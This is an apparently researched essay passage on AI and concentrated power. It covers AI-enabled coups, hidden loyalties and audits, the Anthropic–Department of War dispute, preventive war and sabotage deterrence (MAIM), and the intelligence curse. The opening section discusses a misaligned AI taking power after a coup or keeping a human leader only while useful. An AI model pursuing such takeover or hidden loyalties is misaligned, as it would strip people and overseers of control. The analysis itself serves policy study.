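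Filan replied that a plotter would also need to get the AI into the armed forces sooner than a cautious company would. Davidson agreed that this gives some reason for hope, but he thinks companies will probably deploy their AI everywhere anyway because they won't be very worried about misalignment.

The deterrent therefore depends on what the plotter believes. A president who wrongly thinks an AI is safe will still use it to stage the coup, and may lose power to it afterwards. An apparent success would be some evidence that the AI was trustworthy, since it gave power to the person who asked for it. But a misaligned AI might also leave a human in charge for a while because a human leader was useful, for example to deal with foreign governments.

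A coup could easily increase the chance of an AI takeover, because the plotter would have to give AI a great deal of power while removing the people who might have kept it under control. Preferring a human dictator to a misaligned AI is not a reason to treat preventing coups as less urgent, unless a coup would make an AI takeover less likely.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

One dispute in 2026 was about who decides what military AI may do. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

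Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

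Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised national security work.

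On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

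The government and the developer both had a reasonable claim. An elected government is responsible for national defence and has good reason not to let a private supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out. But the law was not written with autonomous armies in mind, and a developer may see dangers in its own product that lawmakers have not yet addressed.

The dispute exposes a weakness in relying on developers' terms of use. Anthropic kept its prohibitions, but the department could remove Claude and buy from companies that accepted "any lawful use". Prohibitions like Anthropic's only bind a government if all the leading developers insist on them or a law requires them. If one company had the only good model, its refusal would be much harder to get around, but that company would also have a dangerous amount of power over the state.

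Katsas's reasoning also resembles the concern about hidden loyalties, because an army that depends on a company's AI has to worry about what the company has built into it. Independent audits would help when a government distrusts its supplier or the public distrusts the government.

The dispute is not evidence that anyone was planning a coup. The department asked for lawful uses, and a coup is unlawful. Claude also could not have replaced the army. The courts were still acting as a check, since one judge had ruled against the government and the other case was not over.

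### Remedies, and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with hidden loyalties or attempts to get around security. They also propose preventing any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to a large group of robots might need approval from several people, for example, and the robots should come from more than one supplier.

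Some of these rules are hard to write. Security researchers need AI to find software flaws, and auditors may need to build a secretly loyal model to study how to detect one. Filan also worried that AI could enforce the law too well. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and an army that always followed the letter of the law would have put it down. Davidson had no full answer, but pointed out that any automated army will contain some rule for such cases, whether or not its designers thought about them.

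Audits would look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code used to train it. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and check later whether anyone had altered it. In the interview, Davidson said that developers could also deposit copies of their models with an independent body. A plotter could not then destroy the evidence, and auditors could retest the copies years later with better methods.

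Sharing capability deals most directly with exclusive access. If only one person has a dangerous capability, the risk of a coup is at its highest. If everyone has it, terrorists have it too. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different degrees of sharing:

- Military research should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.
- Hacking ability should go first to people who defend critical systems, much as it did in Project Glasswing, and then more widely.
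- AI research ability should go to a developer's employees and outside auditors, so that they can detect hidden loyalties.
- Strategic advice should normally be public. If it is too dangerous for that, all political parties, auditors and trusted foreign governments should still have it.

The recipients would need enough chips as well as the model.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They think that government oversight and technically enforced terms of service would be harder to remove, because no single person controls them. Safeguards might also prevent the opportunity that would have tempted a leader in the first place. But a company's chief executive and a head of state could undo different things:

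| Remedy | What a chief executive could do | What a head of state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the AI | Retrain the model, unless a law or contract requires the rules | Demand a version without them, or change supplier |
| Outside audits | End voluntary audits, but not those required by law | Replace government auditors, or classify their findings |
| Copies held by an independent body | Very little | Seize any copies in the country |
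| Shared capability | Cut off users who depend on the company's servers | Order the company to cut them off |

Voluntary audits are the easiest to weaken. For example, Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks. Requiring audits by law would solve most of that problem with a company, but much less of it with a president who appoints the officials enforcing the law. The best protection against a president is giving AI capabilities to people and institutions the president cannot dismiss, such as legislators, judges, state governments and allies.

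A legislature would also need to be able to keep using its AI. If it reached the AI through a single company's servers, it could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June, perhaps in the middle of a constitutional crisis. Running models from several developers on its own computers would reduce that risk, though each extra copy would give thieves another place to steal a model from.

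## The American nuclear monopoly and the risk of preventive war

A group that used AI to take over one country would still face other countries with their own armies. The closest precedent for one country alone having a weapon that seemed decisive is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. The United States did not conquer the world, or even stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

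Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviets caught up in nuclear weapons, and similar reasoning now appears in debates about AI. A country that expects to fall far behind may prefer to fight while it still can. Unequal access to AI could therefore cause a terrible war even if it never let any country dominate the others.

### What the United States could do with the bomb

After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States had few atomic bombs. It had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Technicians needed around two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. The American armed forces also shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947.

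In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and they thought its army could still advance into Western Europe. The United States also had no realistic way to occupy and govern the country after the bombing.

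The monopoly was not much use in smaller disputes either. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman moved bombers to Britain as a warning, though they could not carry atomic bombs, and the Western allies supplied the city by air for almost a year. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged the Soviets from shooting at the supply planes, but it did not make them lift the blockade quickly.

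### Preventive war or international control

General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic programme before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured striking early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a campaigner for peace, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

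The American government tried to get international control without the threat. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. The authority could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

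The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss inspection later. Neither government had good reason to trust the other to follow through if it acted first. The Americans might find an excuse to keep their bombs after the Soviets had let inspectors in, and the Soviets might keep inspectors out and continue their own secret programme after the Americans had disarmed. The plan had failed by the end of the year.

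With help from spies in the American project, the Soviet Union built a bomb closely based on the one dropped on Nagasaki and tested it on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, before the US government had confirmed the test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the United States might have been able to use its nuclear monopoly to create a single world authority, either by threatening to bomb other countries' nuclear programmes or by bargaining for a stronger United Nations. He did not conclude from American restraint that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would always hold back. Governments are often cautious, uncertain or internally divided, and an AI pursuing its own goals might not be. A small group commanding loyal AI could also avoid many of the disagreements that restrain a government.

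Bostrom probably overstates the strength of the American position. Truman's restraint is some evidence of how a democratic government behaves with a frightening new weapon, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it could win easily and completely.

### Why a country might attack before it falls behind

War is destructive, so two governments should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side hides its strength or bluffs. Another is that one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal later, which Fearon called a commitment problem.

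Preventive war results from a commitment problem. A declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised not to, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thought this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

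A simple version has two periods. In each, two states divide a prize worth 1, which stands for whatever they disagree about. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, but a war in the second period only with probability q. The winner of a war now takes both prizes. War costs the declining state the same amount, c, whenever it comes:

value of war now = 2p − c

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it now is the whole first prize. In the second period the rising state sets the terms, and offers just enough to prevent a war, which is q − c:

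best possible peace = 1 + q − c

The cost is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. The declining state attacks if:

2p > 1 + q

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, war is worth 1.2 and peace is worth at most 1.1, before subtracting the cost from both, so the declining state attacks. If q is 0.3 instead, peace can be worth 1.3, so the state does not attack.

In the first case, both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 0.6 in each period. That is worth 1.2 to the declining state, as much as a war, and it avoids the losses from fighting. But in the second period, the rising state can offer 0.1 or less, and its rival will be too weak to do anything about it. The rising state can't make up for this in advance, because even the whole prize from the first period is too small.

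The result changes if war is very costly. If c is larger than q, the declining state would not fight in the second period, so its rival could offer it nothing then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state. With p at 0.6, it attacks only if c is below 0.2, or a fifth of one period's prize, and a nuclear war would cost far more than that.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general rule that war follows when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings, which makes it less eager to attack. Even so, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in the rising state's chance of winning is enough for war if fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both states care almost as much about the future as the present.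 A slower shift is safer because the two sides can adjust their bargain gradually.

In 1949 the United States was the declining state, since it was losing its monopoly. But its p was not very high, as its own officers had found, and a victory might not have lasted unless American troops stayed to stop the Soviets from rebuilding. Its q was not very low either, since in mid-1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. An attack would have been a bad choice even for a government with no moral objection to killing millions of people.

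The peace got worse for the United States, as the theory predicts. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within a year of the first Soviet nuclear test, and having a bomb was probably one reason he felt safe enough to do it.

### Sabotage as deterrence

With AI, the country without the monopoly would be the one tempted to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly from commitment problems. China might believe an American promise not to exploit superintelligence today and still doubt that anyone could enforce it in five years.

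*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this danger could be a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival gained sole control of superintelligence, and that if every government knows this, none has much reason to seek that control.

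"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried government would start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.

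Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They point out that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible, because the developer loses its progress either way.

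Sabotage is meant to be a much less destructive kind of preventive war. It would also put pressure on the leading state to accept limits. Fearon noted that a rising state may give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In European diplomacy, a country that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. A state leading in AI might similarly slow down, accept inspections or share the technology, and allies already bargain for access to it.

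### Can a rival see what is happening?

A government can stop a dangerous project in time only if it knows about it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in the magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because an advance in algorithms may be invisible from outside. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built with much less computing power than American developers were using.

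The United States might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary cloud computing project as a sign of an AI breakthrough and attack, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Either mistake could be disastrous. If each government also thinks the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first. Spying could reduce the uncertainty, but an agent who can check a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

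Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a runaway improvement in AI to take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and they want inspections to replace some of the spying.

This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make the threat reliable. The CIA was wrong by almost four years about a project that needed uranium mines and large factories, and AI research leaves less to photograph. The governments in Fearon's model have complete information and still fight, so inspections would have to inform a rival and also prevent the sudden jump in power, for example by enforcing a limit on training.

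### When is a project too dangerous?

Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equally clear line that a government must not cross. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that wants to halt superintelligence development, also finds the proposed limits vague and hard to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the limit at "intelligence recursion", when AI does all the research needed to build its successors. They add that vague limits can still deter. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how severe it would have to be. If China began with small acts of sabotage, the United States would also learn how seriously China took the matter before anyone launched a missile.

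Recent experience at AI companies suggests that this line will be hard to find. OpenAI's agents handled a growing share of research tasks during 2026, with no obvious moment when assistance became automation. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic might have passed its warning threshold, even though both had internal data. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less and would have to decide whether to risk a war.

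### Protecting the data centres

A developer could also make sabotage harder by building data centres underground or spreading training over many sites, options Delaney mentions in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate. Hendrycks and colleagues think the largest data centres would be hard to bury because of their size and heat output. Protecting them would also take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on better models, and a rival would see the effort as a warning.

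Better protection for AI projects might make war more likely. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if these projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. A government would then have no intermediate option between protest and bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend leaving projects somewhat vulnerable, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

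Companies would be hard to persuade to follow this advice. Weak security also helps criminals and smaller countries steal the model, and no developer wants to tell its investors that its data centre is in a place that is easy to attack from the air.

A government that is determined enough might race despite the threat of sabotage. Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. The leading country may therefore as well try and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push that country towards slower and less alarming methods.

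### How likely is it to work?

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives a probability for each, using China as the country that falls behind:

- China expects American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely (about 70%).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

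Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figure is rougher than it looks because, as Delaney acknowledges, the claims are not independent. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. Russia might be more willing than China to take the risk, since it has little hope of catching up.

Delaney considers missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside current norms, but those norms may already be weakening. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Stokes, an American analyst, has written that in some circumstances the US government should consider striking Chinese data centres before China develops AGI. However, Iran was already in a conflict, and bombing Gulf states is very different from bombing a nuclear power's territory.

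Fearon returned to the subject thirty years after his original paper, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that AI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival, because the attacker could not test its plan in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep their controls off the internet. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons has much less to fear from falling behind, because its rival could become far richer and still not dare to invade. The country's q would stay fairly high in the two-period model.

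Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless. This seems the most likely way for an AI lead to start a major war, and it could happen even if the country ahead in AI never had the advantage its rival feared.

Other researchers have proposed ways to reduce the incentive for a preventive attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that an attack on its AI would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to prevent it. But resilience also protects the leader's data centres, so it could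 weaken the threat that MAIM depends on.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The atomic bombs of 1949 had no civilian use, but the same data centre can train a military system, answer customers' questions and run a company's accounts. Vaynman and Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this makes ordinary arms control unsuitable, because inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as separate hardware. Until such differences exist, an attacker could easily destroy the wrong target, and even a well-aimed strike would disrupt many people who had nothing to do with the race.

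An AI model is also much easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. Soviet spies had detailed information about the American bomb by 1945, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build their own. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI model the same week. Copying could keep a lead small, which would remove much of the reason for a preventive war. Bombing a data centre might also only delay a project if the developer has a copy of the model elsewhere.

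Finally, the American monopoly ended with a single test, whereas AI improves continuously, and there may never be a day when one country clearly has superintelligence and another doesn't. This gradual progress makes it hard to agree on a limit, but it should also make war less likely. Under Powell's rule, several small shifts in power are much less dangerous than one large one, because each side can renegotiate before the gap becomes intolerable. If a developer automated its research in secret and then revealed an enormous lead, there would be no chance to renegotiate first.

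## Oil states, and rulers who do not need their people's work

A ruler who no longer needs a population's work can also gain power over it without a coup or a war. Some oil-exporting governments are already partly in this position because they rely more on oil money than on their citizens' taxes. Some researchers think AI could put many other governments in the same position, including those of rich democracies.

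### What oil money does to a government

A government funded by taxes has a selfish reason to look after its people, since healthy, educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Taxpayers can also bargain, because the government loses money if they strike, leave or hide their income. An oil-funded government needs only enough workers to extract and ship the oil, and many of them can be foreigners. It can keep taxes low, reward its supporters and pay its security forces without asking anyone else for money.

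Political scientists call countries that live on rent from a resource rentier states. The "resource curse" is the tendency of resource wealth to bring slow growth or bad government. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that in a sample of 113 countries, an average country that relied on fuels and minerals for half its exports grew about 0.9% a year more slowly from 1970 to 2024 than one without resources. Part of the reason may be unstable commodity prices, which have no obvious equivalent in AI. The political effects are more relevant to the comparison with AI.

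Michael Ross's 2001 study of those effects is the best known, with almost 4,000 citations according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. In his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubted that oil causes autocracy. Oil countries might be autocratic for older historical reasons, or autocrats might depend on oil because they have ruined the rest of the economy. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to check whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income grew. They found no general tendency for this to happen. They judged that resource wealth had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of 53 countries that relied on it, and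 might have harmed democracy in only eight.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the curse appeared only around 1980. Most of the earlier years provide little evidence, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. By 2006, 49 did. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often if only countries producing more than $500 worth per person count as oil producers. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that the 53 countries had no comparison group. Those countries had become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

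A plausible explanation for the timing is that oil did little political harm until rulers received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s, those countries' governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Likewise, a government would resemble an oil state only if it collected much of the income from AI. If private companies kept that income, they, rather than the government, would have wealth that did not depend on the public.

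Andersen and Ross are more convincing because they used their opponents' data and can explain the change. But their key period is short and includes the collapse of communism, which brought elections to many countries with little oil. Their result also concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so it is not evidence that oil money destroys existing democracies.

### Norway, Botswana and Oman

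van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, just before geologists found its diamonds. Many people conclude that good institutions prevent the curse if they come first. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about AI, objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to prove this.

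*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money.

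Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil states spend on the public only as much as they need to stay in power. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took over in 1970 during an armed rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. A ruler whose AI could stop any rebellion would not have that reason.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make them money or can threaten their power. Advanced AI could weaken both reasons, in these steps:

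1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then replace more senior ones, because competitors who automate would otherwise beat them.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land.
3. Governments come to rely on taxing those owners.
4. Education and other spending on ordinary people stops paying for itself. A country that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens may fall behind one that spends the money on more AI.
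5. People without work have little money and cannot strike, so they struggle to make anyone change course.

Drago and Laine address the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. They argue that parents may still want them, but that the state might not pay for the school, and parents without jobs might not either.

Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil states have some reason to develop other industries because their oil will run out, but AI will not. They also still need human officials and soldiers, whom AI might replace. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the danger by watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

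### An invented budget

Suppose a country taxes wages at 40% and income from capital, including AI, at 20%. Automation doubles national income but cuts total wages by two-thirds. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Capital income | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 240 | 80 |
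| Tax from capital | 80 | 360 |
| Total revenue | 320 | 440 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 18% |

Before automation, a school programme that costs 15 and raises wages by 10% brings in 24 in extra tax, so the government gains 9. After automation it brings in only 8, so the government loses 7. A power grid improvement that also costs 15 and raises capital income by 5% brings in 4 before automation and 18 afterwards. A government that cared only about money would therefore switch its spending from schools to the power grid.

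The government could still afford the schools more easily than before, because its revenue has grown. But revenue has fallen as a share of national income, from 32% to 22%, which would make it hard to keep public services growing with the economy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) finds a milder version of this problem in a model of the European Union, where governments also tax labour more than capital. In the paper's main scenario, automation increases output by 12%. Government deficits grow by nearly 1% of the economy if public services keep up with demand, but shrink by 1.5% if governments provide only the same services as before.

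### Societies that respond to people because they need them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from governments to whole societies. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But these systems also serve people because they need people to run, which the paper calls implicit alignment. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

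In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to please people as both workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and companies might do most of their business with other automated companies. States would need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it. If AI systems could write and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might last much longer.

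Each change would make the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and then automate more. A company or country that refused to take part would lose ground to those that did.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have little say over a much larger economy run by AI. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford basic needs, perhaps because automated industries outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen without a small group planning it. Even the owners might lose control if their AI's decisions became too fast and complicated for them to check. Distributing AI more equally would not solve that problem, because every owner would still have a reason to hand over more decisions.

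Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. Historically, people have organised against changes that harmed them, and fear of AI could provoke a serious conflict long before machines did most of the work. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power gradually and without resistance. It is less reassuring about how the conflict would end, because unemployed people could not stop production the way striking factory workers could.

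### Equal access without equal ownership

These arguments suggest that giving everyone the same AI might not prevent a catastrophe. If a translator and all of the translator's clients get free, unlimited use of the best model in the world, the clients no longer need a translator. The translator loses that income even though everyone has equal access. Someone who owned a large share of the AI company could be rich without ever using the model.

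The harm in this case comes from two other causes: people's work has lost its value, and most people own little that has gained value. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, helps to separate this harm from the danger of monopoly. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, explores a catastrophe that may be unlikely, with three parts:

- A few AI companies absorb much of the world economy, helped by governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals. The companies could then punish a country by withdrawing services it cannot do without.
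- The rich no longer depend on workers, so they have no reason to support public education or a basic income.
- People stop learning difficult skills because AI has made them seem pointless, and human productivity collapses.

Carvalho notes that only the monopoly depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading developers. Strong competition could make AI cheap for everyone and still leave most people with nothing to sell.

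Wide access would still let people without capital get good medical and legal advice for almost nothing. They could also use AI to understand what their government was doing and organise against it. Cheap models would limit the developers' profits, though landlords and energy companies, rather than workers, might collect much of the gain.

Access is probably most valuable while AI still makes people more productive. A nurse or a shopkeeper with good tools can earn more and save some of it before machines can do the whole job. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them, and eventually to give everyone AI that they control. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, by the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, also recommends cheap tools and wide training, but Ng does not expect the market alone to provide them. Carmakers, for example, want as many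 customers as possible but sell few cars to people with no earnings.

Access is closer to ownership if it includes compute. A person's access to a chatbot is worth little to an employer who has the same chatbot. But someone with a permanent share of a data centre would own capital they could rent out, which would protect them much better than a free subscription.

### Who would own an automated economy?

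Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become far more important. At present, workers benefit when the rich invest more. A bakery with two bakers gains little from a tenth oven. As it adds ovens, the return on each one falls and the bakers become more valuable. If machines could run and build other machines, extra ones would stay useful without extra workers, and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners.

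Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which does not help produce chips or robots.

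The gap could also keep growing, because rich people save more and can invest in promising companies before those companies go public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If AI companies such as Anthropic sold shares to the public, more people could invest, but only those with money to spare.

Poor countries have a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment and moving low-wage workers into more productive work. If those workers were no longer needed, each country's income would depend largely on the capital it already had.

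Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts it will approach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people, or capital to keep growing forever without its returns falling too low to attract savers. Rapid progress might slow this growth because it makes existing chips lose value sooner, and investors want compensation for the loss. Capital's share might therefore stop at 60 or 70%.

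Workers could do well in that case. If the economy tripled and their share halved, they would still earn 50% more in total. But rulers could become less dependent on workers long before that share reached zero, so Albrecht's argument is a better answer to fears of poverty than to fears of lost influence.

### Would people still pay for human work?

Some people may always prefer a human musician or nurse. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, shows how even a weak preference could keep wages high. It measures a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work:

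satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machines can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction, and human work up to 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and prices depend on how much buyers value an extra unit. If L stays at 1, people spend about 9% of their money on human work when K is 1, about 52% when K is 5, and about 99% when K is 10, because they then have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them.

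Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Other things, such as beautiful beaches, will also stay scarce. Countries and companies may spend without limit on weapons, lawyers and advertising because each wants more than its rivals. Going to a concert also leaves less time for machine-made entertainment that might be far better. Today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. A few stars might also collect most of the money, so everyone else would gain little.

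### Can voters keep their share?

Retired people are a good counterexample to the intelligence curse. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway's voters have also kept control of their government despite its large oil revenues. If a country already has fair elections and independent courts when AI income arrives, those institutions may well survive.

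But neither pensioners nor Norway show what would happen under full automation. Pensioners are supported by workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Elections would also protect people less if they could neither withhold their work nor count on soldiers to refuse an unlawful order.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that democracy does not have to depend on the value of labour, and that redistribution could become easier because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. They favour a steep global tax on capital.

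Capital is hard to tax because it can move. If investors earn 5% a year and put all new investment into a low-tax country, it takes around a decade for that country to have twice as much capital as a high-tax country that started with the same amount. If automation raised returns to 100%, this would take a year or less. Governments could tax land and minerals, which cannot move, but income from natural resources is only about 5% of the world's total.

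*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the text that AI models process, recommends passing such taxes before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It exaggerates the comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its advice on timing is sensible because workers have more influence now than they would after losing their jobs. But Albrecht warns that taxing capital while companies still need workers reduces investment and therefore wages. A tax that began only when wages fell below a set share of national income would avoid much of this problem, though a later government could repeal it.

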